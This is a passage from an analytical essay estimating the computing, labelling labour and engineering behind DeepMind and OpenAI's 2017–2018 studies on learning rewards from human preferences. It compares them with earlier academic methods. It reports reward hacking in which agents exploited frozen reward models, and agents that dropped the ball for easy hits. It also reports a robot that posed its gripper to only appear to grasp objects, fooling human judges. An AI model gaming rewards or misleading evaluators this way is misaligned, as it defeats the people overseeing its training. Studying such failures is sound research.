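If the team had rented the machine used in the 2017 experiments at the same $25 a day, a run would have cost about $260, or about $365 at the list price of $35 a day. But DQfD plays only one copy of the game, so it gains little from 16 CPUs. A quarter of that machine, with a K80 GPU at the reduced price of November 2017, would have cost about $0.64 an hour, or $160 a run.

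| Machine | 342 runs | 450 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 CPUs and one GPU at $25 a day | $89,000 | $117,000 |
| The same at $35 a day | $125,000 | $164,000 |
| 4 CPUs and one GPU at $0.64 an hour | $55,000 | $72,000 |

All of these prices are illustrative, because nobody outside DeepMind knows which machines the team used or what they cost the company.

Two further tests add to the total. In one, the team froze a fully trained reward model for each game and trained a new agent with it. With three seeds, that makes 27 runs. In the other, the team added mistakes to the synthetic labels at several rates, and each rate adds another 27 runs if it also had three seeds. The text does not list the rates. If there were four, the two tests took 135 runs and cost about $35,000 at $25 a day. That would bring the study to between 477 and 585 runs, costing $124,000 to $152,000.

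Time might have been a bigger obstacle than price. One machine would have needed almost ten years for the 342 runs, and twenty machines about six months. In the peer reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer questioned a claim that Atari is simple enough for running many experiments, "unless you're a large industrial research lab". In the published version, the corresponding sentence presents the diversity of the games as a strength instead.

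A study of this size was not unusual at DeepMind. Hester and colleagues tested three algorithms on 42 games, with four trials each. Two of the algorithms played the games while they trained, which makes 336 long runs. Hessel and colleagues trained Rainbow and six reduced versions on 57 games. Even with one run per game, that is 399 runs and about 96,000 GPU-hours.

Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimate 34,200 GPU-hours for the finished Rainbow agent alone, based on 57 games, five runs per game and five days per run. They assume five runs because that is common practice in the field. In their view the result "could have only come from a large research laboratory", because a P100 GPU cost about $6,000 and a typical academic group couldn't afford several. At five days per run, the 342 to 450 runs of the 2018 study would have taken between 41,000 and 54,000 GPU-hours,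 so their argument applies at least as strongly to that study.

Later algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed for this kind of training. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021) came close to the original agent's median score with 7.5 hours of training on one GPU. At that speed, 342 runs would take about 107 days on a single machine, not counting the time needed for a reward model.

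### What did the computing buy?

The number of games in which the agents with demonstrations and labels beat imitation depends on which label schedules are included. They beat imitation on every schedule in six of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues give the number as seven for about 1,000 labels, but elsewhere they write that Private Eye was the only exception.

The appendix also compares the agents with DQfD trained on the true reward. In the table below, the learned reward comes from the full schedule with demonstrations and automatic labels.

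| Game | Expert's average score | DQfD with learned reward | DQfD with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

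The learned reward did better than the true one in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games, by a wide margin in Seaquest and Breakout. The comparison favours the true reward, since an agent trained on it gets a reward at every step, while the labels cover at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps. It is still useful because a reviewer quoted by NeurIPS asked for it, worried that synthetic labels merely help the agent to rebuild the game's own reward. If they do, these results show that the rebuilt reward was usually inaccurate.

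The paper reports superhuman results in Pong and Enduro, but the expert lost at Pong on average and never did better than a draw. In Breakout, the agents' average of 85 was higher than the expert's best score of 79. The paper does not count this game as superhuman, and its results varied a lot between runs.

Switching to the slower algorithm raised scores in some games and lowered them in others. Without demonstrations and on the full schedule, the new agent scored 100 in Breakout, where the 2017 agent had scored 20, and 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 agent had scored 0. But despite having more labels, it scored 3,000 rather than 10,000 in BeamRider and 5,800 rather than 13,000 in Q\*bert, and it was slightly behind in Pong and Seaquest. Each of these runs used ten times as much computing as a run in 2017. The extra computing made it possible to use demonstrations, which improved results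 in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Hero and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

The experiment with frozen reward models is probably the most important for later work. Although these models had already learned from thousands of labels, they did not help significantly in any game, and they made the results much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agents found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the actual score collapsed, which researchers call reward hacking. When labelling continues during training, people or software can mark such behaviour as bad as soon as it appears.

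The 2017 ablation with early labels had already shown that labelling has to continue, though that failure could have happened because the labels covered only early play. This can't explain the failure in 2018, because the frozen reward models came from the most successful run for each game and were trained on labels from all stages of training. Even a good reward model has gaps, and a new agent that trains against it for long enough may find them.

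The tests with mistaken labels help explain why human labels did worse than synthetic ones in some games. People gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of cases. Mistakes at this rate made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the cause was instead that people rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring. Some of the resulting agents learned to drop the ball to get an easy hit at the restart.

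### Which findings needed the full grid?

Some of these results are so clear that a few runs would have shown them. The table lists the smallest set of runs that could plausibly support each finding, priced at $260 a run.

| Finding | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone lead nowhere in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but demonstrations help | 2 games × 2 set-ups × 3 seeds = 12 | $3,100 |
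| Agents exploit a frozen reward model | 3 games × 2 runs, one to train the model and one with it frozen = 6 | $1,600 |
| About 1,100 labels are enough to beat imitation in most games | 9 games × 3 seeds = 27 | $7,000 |
| Demonstrations typically halve the human time needed for a given score | 9 games × 2 set-ups × 4 schedules × 3 seeds = 216 | $56,000 |

Only the last finding depends on most of the grid, because it compares entire curves that plot score against human effort. A group that wanted to know whether the method works could have obtained the other findings for about $12,000. The curves are the main result for someone deciding how to divide an expert's time between playing and labelling.

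The smaller versions rely on hindsight, though, because a team that doesn't yet know which games are informative cannot choose the right three. If it had frozen the reward model only in games other than Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it might have concluded that freezing is harmless. A team also needs to test many games to find out that the effect of demonstrations differs between them. Demonstrations were harmful in Enduro and made no significant difference in several other games.

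Three seeds are also few for a noisy game. In Breakout, the score depends heavily on whether the agent learns to dig a tunnel and bounce the ball behind the wall. If half of all agents learn this, all three runs or none will do so in one case out of four, making the set-up look much better or worse than it is. With the five seeds that Castro describes as common, the three main set-ups would have needed 540 runs instead of 324. Even with all this computing, Ibarz and colleagues found no clear relation between labels and score in Breakout or Seaquest.

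Using smaller games would also have reduced the compute needed. Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the Rainbow study on simple control tasks and on MinAtar, a 2019 set of miniature Atari games on which training an agent takes 12 to 14 hours on a P100. They too found that combining all the improvements works best, though one improvement that had helped on full Atari sometimes hurt performance when used alone. Castro remarks that it is much easier to revisit a result than to discover it. Whether the 2018 findings would also hold on smaller games is an open question.

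### Computing that the paper doesn't count

The appendix on unsuccessful ideas shows that the team trained more agents than it reported. Besides the attempts described earlier, with shared networks and with a network already trained on photographs, the team tried two algorithms that predict a range of possible rewards instead of an average, but could not get either to train stably. Trying to make the reward model learn from unlabelled screens helped little, and asking for labels on pairs of expert clips didn't change performance. Phasing out the imitation penalty during training raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so this idea alone took runs on at least three games.

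Another entry describes a bug in which the software blanked out the score in slightly different places in the demonstrations and in the agent's own screens. This mismatch reduced scores to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations. The team noticed it by accident. They then tried to make the agent more robust with noise and stronger regularization, but both made performance much worse.

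In a footnote, the team reports further runs with half of the demonstrations, which scored about as well as runs with all of them. Even on a single schedule, nine games with three seeds each would make 27 runs. The team also tried giving the reward model the agent's actions as input, and chose the scale of the rewards by experiment because training was very sensitive to it.

The appendix describes about eleven failed changes, counting variants separately. If the team tried each change once on three games, that took 33 runs and cost about $8,600. If it tried each on all nine games with three seeds, that took 297 runs, nearly as many as the 342 published runs, and cost about $77,000. The true figure is probably closer to the lower estimate, because a team can stop an unstable run early and has little reason to repeat a clear failure. The delay is harder to avoid, since each run took ten days.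 A team that tried the eleven changes one after another and let each run finish would have waited almost four months for the results.

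## How much engineering and human labour did the work take, and who supplied it?

People wrote the software, judged the clips and, for the 2018 study, recorded the games that the agent imitated. Judging took between half an hour and about nine hours per run, and at the US minimum wage all the human labels in both papers would have cost less than $1,400. Neither paper states how many months of staff time the software took, but OpenAI later released a version with fewer than 1,000 lines of code, which suggests a fairly small project for a team that already had working reinforcement-learning agents. The surviving evidence suggests that people at OpenAI ran the labelling in 2017 and that DeepMind supplied most of what was new in 2018.

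### Three programs and a web page

In the 2017 system, three programs ran at the same time without waiting for one another: one trained the agent, one showed clips to people and one fitted the reward models. The agent therefore kept training when a labeller took a break. The drawback was that how much feedback had shaped the policy at any moment depended on how fast people worked.

Programs that run asynchronously can be hard to combine with machine learning. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei, one of the researchers behind both preference studies, said this had caused trouble for Universe, an OpenAI project meant to let agents play thousands of browser games. OpenAI was rebuilding Universe in a more synchronous form at the time. The 2018 preference study also switched to having its agent and reward model take turns instead of running everything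 at once.

Contractors labelled the clips on a web page, where the left and right arrow keys chose a clip, the up key recorded a tie and the down key meant "can't tell". The server sometimes ran out of clips, in which case contractors had instructions to wait a minute and refresh the page.

Christiano and colleagues found that the human time needed per clip grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length, except when clips were very short. People then spent most of their time working out what was happening, so shortening the clips further saved almost nothing. The team tried to choose the shortest length at which the time was still roughly proportional.

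### Hiding the reward from the agent

The 2017 team blacked out the Atari scores, as well as the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, which also show how well the agent is doing.

The ends of episodes also reveal information. On Atari, the team hid the loss of a life or a game from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode. A robot normally starts again after it falls over, but the team replaced this restart with a penalty. When software supplied the labels, it also counted a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong.

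These changes made the test stricter, but they could make a game harder to learn. In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface before it runs out of air, which the 2018 agents never learned to do. Ibarz and colleagues explain that the penalty for ending a game was small, and an agent could more than make up for it by spending the extra time shooting enemies.

The standard reward functions for the robot tasks subtract points for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. People can't see torques in a video, so the team removed this penalty.

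The predicted rewards also needed rescaling. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it changes how strongly a reinforcement-learning algorithm reacts to each reward. The software shifted the predictions to an average of zero and, on Atari, scaled them to a standard deviation of 0.05. For example, if the raw predictions had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a prediction of 0.9 would be two standard deviations above the average and would become 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. With this scale, the 2017 team could keep the A2C settings that worked for the real game score. The 2018 team used the same standard deviation and repeated the rescaling every 100,000 steps.

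### RL-Teacher

In 2017 OpenAI released RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the system. It contains a reward model that works with any agent, a web application for labelling, and an example agent with a choice of three reinforcement-learning algorithms. RL-Teacher has fewer than 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents.

That exclusion matters because the agents contain the reinforcement-learning algorithms and account for much of the difficulty. RL-Teacher could use existing code for them. One algorithm came from OpenAI's Baselines collection. Kevin Frans had published a fast version of TRPO, and Max Harms, who wrote substantial portions of RL-Teacher, integrated and tuned it. The part specific to learning from preferences was small, but it needed a reliable agent to work with.

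*rl-teacher*, the guide published with the code, presents the release as an implementation of the full 2017 system, but the release is simpler in several ways. It covers the simulated robots and not Atari, so it doesn't need image networks or covered scores. Harms published a separate version for Atari. In the guide, one user labels clips in a browser, so there are no contractor shifts to organise. The labelling schedule is also simpler, with the rate of synthetic labels decaying exponentially towards a chosen total. When a person does the labelling, the software by default requests a label every few seconds.

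The guide also describes setup work that a line count doesn't include. The user needs a MuJoCo licence, a database, a web server, a second server for the videos and publicly readable storage on Google's cloud. On a server without a monitor, the user must also install a virtual display, because the software has to draw the robot to make the clips.

Users following the guide train the agent first on the true reward, then on 1,400 synthetic labels, and only then on labels from a person. This order helps them find faults before anyone spends an hour labelling clips. If the agent fails on the true reward, the problem is in the simulator or the reinforcement-learning code. If it succeeds there but fails on synthetic labels, the reward model is the likely cause.

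### Labelling in shifts

In 2017, contractors used a spreadsheet to sign up for labelling slots. They could start up to 10 minutes early or late for the robot tasks and up to 30 minutes for Atari. The team needed a timetable because the agent needed many labels early in training and fewer later.

For each Atari game, the team collected 500 labels on random play before reinforcement learning began and 5,000 during training. It lowered the labelling rate every 5 million steps, roughly in proportion to

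5 million / (T + 5 million)

where T is the number of steps so far. (The 2017 paper counts T in frames, but the 2018 paper uses the same formula with agent steps.) A run of 50 million steps has ten stages of 5 million, and the rates in these stages are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10 of the initial rate. The fractions add up to 2.93, so the first stage takes 5,000 / 2.93, or about 1,707 labels.

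If a run takes 24 hours, each stage lasts 2.4 hours, or 144 minutes. The paper estimates that 5,000 labels take five hours, or 3.6 seconds each. At that pace, the work is distributed as follows.

| Stage of the run | Labels | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 30 minutes |
| First | 1,707 | 102 minutes |
| Second | 854 | 51 minutes |
| Fifth | 341 | 20 minutes |
| Tenth | 171 | 10 minutes |

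One person would be busy for most of the first stage but have very little to do by the evening. Sharing the day among several contractors solves this but makes the labels less consistent.

The contractors followed the timetable only approximately, and this affected the results. Christiano and colleagues attribute the Hopper robot's irregular progress to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule. On Atari, training with human labels often worked only as well as training with 40% fewer synthetic labels. The team suggests this may be due to labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, or bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow part of the game. Better management of the labelling might have fixed the last two problems.

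One of the authors labelled the clips for Reacher and Cheetah because the team was short of time. The authors themselves also taught the three new behaviours, including the backflip.

The 2018 team collected human labels in batches, about every six hours. Under the full schedule, the first batch during training contained about 565 labels, or 45 minutes of work at the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour. The last contained about 58 labels, or five minutes of work. Nobody had to be at the screen while the agent played, but a ten-day run needed about 42 labelling sessions. At four sessions a day, some would have fallen at night unless the agent waited until morning or the labellers lived in different time zones.

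### What the contractors needed to know

The contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning, and in 2017 they received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Whoever wrote these descriptions had to understand the task well. For Hopper, for example, contractors had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre, defined as the joint nearest the pointed end, moved further to the right, and use the centre's height as a tie-breaker.

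Whoever wrote the instructions therefore did some of the work of designing a reward. The clearest case is Ant, a four-legged robot, where contractors had to put standing upright ahead of speed. Human labels clearly outperformed synthetic ones on this task, apparently because of this instruction, according to Christiano and colleagues. The standard reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The comparison is good evidence that people can teach the robot, but part of the human labels' advantage came from the choice of what to ask the contractors.

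Contractors were instructed to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging any clips from it, and to judge only what happened in the clip, regardless of how the agent had got into that situation. A contractor who worked on all seven games would have spent 35 minutes playing, which the paper's estimate of labelling time doesn't appear to include.

The 2018 contractors were also told to judge only the visible outcome, but they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this left agents stuck repeating behaviour that made no progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

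People can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A fix like this takes little code, but someone has to watch the agent closely enough to notice the problem.

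### How many hours of labelling?

The label costs in the table are based on the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and the reported labelling speeds. These were an average of three to five seconds per label for 2017 and a rate of 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, for 2018.

| | Robots, 2017 | Atari, 2017 | Atari, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per run | 700 | 5,500 | 6,800 |
| Time per run | 35–58 minutes | 4.6–7.6 hours | 9.1 hours |
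| Cost per run | $4–$7 | $33–$55 | $66 |
| Runs with human labels | 8 | 7 | 9 full, 9 with half the labels |
| Human labels in total | 5,600 | 38,500 | 91,800 |
| Total time | 5–8 hours | 32–53 hours | 122 hours |
| Total cost | $34–$56 | $233–$388 | $887 |

Christiano and colleagues report 30 minutes to five hours of human time per experiment. Five hours is enough for 5,500 labels only if each took about 3.3 seconds, near the fast end of the range they give for time per label. At the 2018 pace, the labels for a 2017 Atari run would have taken 7.3 hours and cost $53, not the $36 in their footnote. Both sums are small, but at $53 the labels would have cost more than the machine.

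The papers do not state what the contractors earned. At $15 an hour, all the human labels in both studies would have cost between $2,400 and $2,800. This estimate excludes clips that people marked as "can't tell", time spent waiting for the server, and the work of recruiting and supervising contractors.

Human labour would have been a much larger expense without synthetic labels. The three main set-ups of the 2018 study each used four label schedules, which add up to 6,800 + 3,400 + 1,700 + 1,133 = 13,033 labels per game and seed. Across nine games, three seeds and three set-ups, software supplied 81 × 13,033 labels, or about 1.06 million. At 750 labels an hour, people would have needed about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks of 40 hours, at a cost of $10,200. A funded project could afford that, but the work would be hard to organise because every label has to arrive at the right point in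 a run.

Synthetic labels are possible only because Atari games and the standard robot tasks already have a reward. For a task like the backflip, a team that wanted averages over several seeds would have had to label each run by hand.

### What share of the agent's experience did people judge?

The labels for a 2017 Atari run covered at most 275,000 of its 50 million agent steps, or 0.55%, as calculated earlier. The full 2018 schedule covered at most 340,000 steps, or 0.68%. For the backflip, each of the 900 labels compared two 1.5-second clips, so together they covered 45 minutes of about 70 hours of experience, or 1.1%.

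Leike and colleagues gave the lower figure of about 0.1% in DeepMind's announcement, and Christiano and colleagues gave it in their abstract on the conference's website. In their paper's discussion, Christiano and colleagues claim a reduction of roughly three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000, which matches 0.1%. A figure of 0.55% is a reduction by a factor of about 180.

The 0.1% figure may come from a mix-up of units. Dividing 275,000 agent steps by 200 million frames gives 0.14%, but each agent step covers four frames. Anyone who used the 0.1% figure to plan a similar Atari experiment would expect about a fifth of the labelling that the 2017 runs involved.

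### The demonstrations

A preference label contains very little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that people convey only a few hundred bits an hour this way, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A person who plays the game instead produces 15 recorded actions a second, or 54,000 an hour. Many of these actions are predictable, but together they show the agent how to reach parts of the game that it would not find by itself.

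The recordings for the nine games contain 48 episodes and 303,597 agent steps, or 5.6 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The shortest set, for Breakout, lasts 12 minutes, and the longest, for Q\*bert, lasts 84 minutes.

In Montezuma's Revenge, 20 minutes of recorded expert play improved performance in a way that nine hours' worth of labels could not. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode of about four minutes, improved performance significantly.

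The playing time was therefore cheap. Even at an invented rate of $50 an hour for a professional game tester, 5.6 hours would cost $280. This estimate excludes failed attempts, recording software and the expert's earlier practice, and it assumes that such a person is available. Ibarz and colleagues relied on existing recordings, which limited the games they could test.

### Who did what in 2017?

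The 2017 paper has six authors. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. DeepMind announced the results on 12 June and OpenAI on 13 June, and each named the other's researchers as collaborators. The paper does not list what each author did.

Brown probably kept the labelling running. In their instructions, contractors were told to contact "@tom" on Slack, a workplace chat service, if no clips appeared for more than a couple of minutes, and Brown is the paper's only author called Tom. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues list him at Google Brain, another research group at Google, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI.

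The code release supports the same conclusion. SourcePulse's *Tom Brown*, a profile in a directory of open-source software, lists RL-Teacher as his project, under an account name that also appears in his email address on the 2017 paper. The guide to the code thanks Christiano and Amodei for the design of the system and mentions none of the three DeepMind authors. But RL-Teacher was released later, so its credits do not prove who wrote the software for the original experiments. DeepMind's researchers may have written the Atari part, which the release does not include.

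The paper thanks Tyler Adkisson, Mandy Beri, Jessica Richards, Heather Tran and other, unnamed contractors. It does not state which organisation hired them.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" doesn't state who paid for the machines. The price in its footnote on costs comes from Google's cloud service. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, but anyone could rent those machines, and OpenAI's own RL-Teacher also stores its clips on Google's cloud. The 2017 machine costs therefore cannot be assigned to DeepMind. The labelling system seems to have been mainly OpenAI's work.

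### What DeepMind supplied in 2018

The 2018 paper has four authors from DeepMind (Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Shane Legg) and two from OpenAI (Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei). Leike, Legg and Amodei had also worked on the first paper. This time the first author was from DeepMind, which also contributed the main additions.

The most important addition was DeepMind's own DQfD agent, which the preference team used with its standard architecture and settings. The recordings also came from the DQfD project, so the team did not have to find an expert player. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks two of DQfD's developers, Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin, for feedback and discussions.

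A group outside DeepMind could read the DQfD paper, but it would have had to write and debug its own implementation or find someone else's. The bug with the covered score, described earlier, suggests how hard the debugging could be.

The reward model's design and the wording of the contractors' task came from the 2017 study. Ashwin Kakarla, Ethel Morgan and Yannis Assael helped set up the human experiments for the 2018 paper. Labellers, whom the paper does not name, did "many hours of meticulous work", according to its acknowledgements. The work therefore involved more people than the listed authors.

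In Wiblin and Harris's 2018 interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike says that DeepMind employs research engineers who help researchers with implementation and are very good at getting models to work, which leaves the researchers more time for conceptual questions. A doctoral student would often have to do both jobs.

The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small, but they could draw on colleagues, code and equipment from much larger research programmes. When Wiblin spoke to Amodei in 2017, OpenAI had about 55 employees, and its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to join within weeks. Leike says that few people worked on safety at DeepMind.

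Leike also says that the field was much shorter of skilled people than of money. He was recruiting for a well-funded company at the time, so his remark is weak evidence about university budgets. It fits the 2017 study, whose published runs cost about as much as one researcher's monthly salary. It fits the 2018 study less well, because the estimated $89,000 to $117,000 for that study's main runs would have paid a researcher for 15 to 20 months at the hypothetical $6,000 a month used earlier.

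## What were academic preference-learning groups doing in the same years?

Academic groups had been training agents from human ratings and comparisons since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues took their basic method from two of them. These groups worked on much smaller tasks. In some projects, researchers chose a few features to describe the behaviour and used people's answers only to work out how much each feature mattered. In others, people scored an agent live while it acted. In 2017, researchers used live scoring to teach a real robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, and to train agents that beat most of their trainers at an Atari game after 15 minutes. Most of this work needed far less computing than the two company studies, but one university project trained deep reinforcement-learning agents on Atari for about as long per run as Christiano's team did.

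### The direct ancestors

The closest precedent for the clip comparisons is a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. Christiano and colleagues write that their way of asking for feedback closely follows it. Wilson's team assumed that the person has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip comes closer to it. The target policy was a weighted sum of features that a researcher had picked and coded by hand. The software used Bayesian inference to update the probability of every possible set of weights after each answer. The agent acted on the most probable target policy, without any reinforcement learning.

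Wilson's team also used software to give the answers, which it drew from the same Bayesian model that the method used to interpret them. Such a test shows that the inference works when people behave exactly as the model assumes, but not whether people behave that way. Christiano and colleagues doubted that the method would work with real people or on complex tasks. Wilson's team assumed, too, that they could reset the system to any state, so that both clips could start from the same situation. Christiano and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2017 because an arbitrary situation in an Atari game may not be a sensible one, so their labellers had to compare clips with different starting points.

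In 2012, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published the other main precursor to the method Christiano and colleagues used, and they extended it in 2014 with Jean-Christophe Souplet. It had the same loop of learning a reward from comparisons, improving the policy, and asking for more comparisons. The reward was linear in hand-coded features. The tasks were either small and discrete or continuous with four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), whereas the 2017 robot tasks had dozens.

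Akrour's team asked people to compare whole trajectories instead of clips. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's team, using less than ten times as much human time. Dividing the 2017 totals of 700 and 5,500 labels by 100 suggests that Akrour's team needed 7 to 55 comparisons per task. Each must have taken more than ten times as long as a 2017 label, so at least 30 to 50 seconds.

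These descriptions come from a team that had reason to stress how much harder its own tasks were. However, the team added one task, Pendulum, to its 2017 experiments because it was about as complex as the tasks in earlier papers. In Pendulum, a cart balances a pole. It was one of the simplest of the team's eight robot tasks.

Other groups studied which questions to ask people and what type of answer to collect. Christian Daniel and colleagues (2014, 2015) studied active reward learning, in which people give ratings where the software's estimate of the reward is least certain. Christiano and colleagues describe their rule for choosing clips as similar. Layla El Asri and colleagues (2016) learned rewards from scores. Two of her colleagues on that work, Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin, also worked on DQfD.

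By 2017 the field was large enough for Christian Wirth, Akrour and two co-authors to publish a 46-page survey of it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin, sorts the older methods by what they learned from preferences. Wilson's team learned a policy directly. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) learned a model that predicts preferences. Akrour's team learned a reward function, as did Wirth's team in a 2016 paper on model-free preference-based reinforcement learning. The company studies later did the same.

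### Asking the most useful question

At Stanford, Dorsa Sadigh worked on learning as much as possible from each answer. In a 2017 paper, she and her colleagues had software generate its own questions by searching the continuous space of possible trajectories for the pair whose comparison would provide the most information. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) developed a faster version of this method in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*.

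The reward is again a weighted sum of features. For a trajectory A, write φ(A) for its list of feature values and w for the list of weights, so that the reward is w·φ(A), each weight times its feature, all added up. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·φ(A) − w·φ(B)))

This is the same Bradley-Terry formula that the company studies used, rewritten in terms of the gap between the two rewards. With rewards of 2 and 1, it again gives a probability of 0.73. Both lines of work model the person's choice in the same way but represent the reward differently.

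The software represents its uncertainty with 1,000 sampled sets of weights, any of which might be right. Each answer lowers the probability of the sets that predicted the other answer. Bıyık and Sadigh call this removing volume, and they choose the question whose less informative answer would remove the most volume. If half of the probable weights predict A and half predict B, either answer removes about half of them. If 90% predict A, the answer "A" removes only about 10%, and it is also the more likely answer.

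In the 2017 version, the person has to wait before each question while the software draws new samples and solves an optimisation problem. Bıyık and Sadigh instead generate ten questions at a time. The person waits less often but has to answer more questions in total, because the software chooses the later questions in a batch without knowing the answers to the earlier ones.

Taking the ten best questions works badly because they tend to be almost identical. The researchers tried several remedies, such as sorting the candidates into groups and taking one from each. In another, called successive elimination, the software starts with the 200 best of 500,000 candidates. It repeatedly finds the two most similar and discards the less informative one, until ten remain.

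They also proved a worst-case limit on how many extra questions batching could require. To remove at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy removes, successive elimination needs at most b × ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. For ε = 0.05, that is about 30 times as many with batches of ten (10 × 3.0) and three times as many with one question at a time. The bound is very pessimistic because they assumed in the proof that the software learns nothing from nine questions in every ten. It also doesn't account for sampling errors.

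Bıyık and Sadigh tested the method on an abstract linear system and five simulated tasks: driving a car, landing a spacecraft, getting a car up a hill, swimming, and tossing a ball. In the simulations they generated the answers from a randomly chosen set of weights, so they could measure how close the software came to recovering those weights. They then used the method to learn how people wanted a car to drive and a robot to toss a ball. They published their code.

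### Four weights or 64,000

An invented example shows why a linear reward can be learned from so few answers. Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car cares only about speed and distance from other cars. Trajectory A has speed 0.8 and distance 0.2, and trajectory B has speed 0.3 and distance 0.7. A is 0.5 higher in speed and 0.5 lower in distance, so if the passenger prefers A, the weight on speed must be greater than the weight on distance.

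Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change any preference, so only their direction matters, and it can be given as an angle between 0° and 360°. The first answer leaves a range of 180°. A well-chosen second question leaves 90°, and a third leaves 45°. After ten perfect answers, the remaining range is 360° / 2¹⁰, or about a third of a degree.

More features make the search only slightly harder. With four features, about one direction in 890 lies within 10° of the true one. Finding one that close takes at least log₂ 890, or about ten, error-free answers. If one answer in ten is random, as both company teams assumed, each answer provides at most 0.71 bits of information instead of one, and the minimum rises to 14. Real questions never split the possibilities perfectly, so a few tens of answers is a realistic number.

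The reward model for Atari starts from pixels. Its layers contain the following weights, assuming as before that the filters stay inside the image.

| Part of the network | Arithmetic | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 7 × 7 × 4 × 16 | 3,136 |
| Second | 5 × 5 × 16 × 16 | 6,400 |
| Third and fourth | 2 × (3 × 3 × 16 × 16) | 4,608 |
| Fully connected layer | 7 × 7 × 16 × 64 | 50,176 |
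| Output | 64 × 1 | 64 |
| Total | | 64,384 |

The Atari network has about 12 weights for each of its 5,500 labels, whereas the car example has three or four answers for each weight. The labels cannot determine the Atari network's weights, but they don't need to, because many different settings of the weights rank typical clips the same way. Some of these settings give absurd rewards for unusual screens, which is why the company teams needed regularization, held-out labels and fresh labels throughout training.

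The amount of arithmetic differs even more. Comparing 500,000 candidate questions under 1,000 sets of four weights takes 500,000 × 1,000 × 4, or 2 billion, multiply-adds. This is 4 billion operations for each batch of ten questions, or 12 billion for 30 questions. Training the reward models in a 2017 Atari run took up to 14.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, about a million times as many. The figure for the car excludes drawing the samples, simulating the trajectories and planning the car's behaviour, but an ordinary computer could do the main calculation in seconds.

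The linear method is efficient because a person has already chosen the features. That person had to decide that speed and distance matter, be right that nothing else does, and write code to measure them. This is a reasonable amount of work for a driving simulator, which already records where every car is. Seven Atari games would need seven sets of features, each with its own way of recognising ships, fish or blocks. Convolutional networks learn the features instead, which avoids this work but takes more labels and computing.

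The 2017 team may not have needed a neural network to represent the reward for the simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues note that all of these rewards are second-degree polynomials of the inputs, so the team could have learned them in a simpler way. For a Hopper model with 14 inputs, such a polynomial has 14 linear terms and 14 × 15 / 2 = 105 squares and products, for a total of 119 weights, compared with 5,056 in the two-layer network. The team chose the network because it also works for rewards that don't have this form, such as the one for the backflip. An academic method with 119 ready-made features might have needed fewer than 700 labels on the standard tasks, but nobody seems to have tested this at the time.

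### Feedback while the agent acts

In the other academic approach, a person watches the agent and presses a button when it does something good or bad, instead of making comparisons. Zhang and colleagues call this evaluative feedback and show that researchers disagreed about how to interpret a button press.

In the simplest reading, it means that the action was right or wrong. A method called Advise, by Shane Griffith and colleagues (2013), allows for mistakes by assuming that the person is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" judgements, the probability that it is the right one is

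C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

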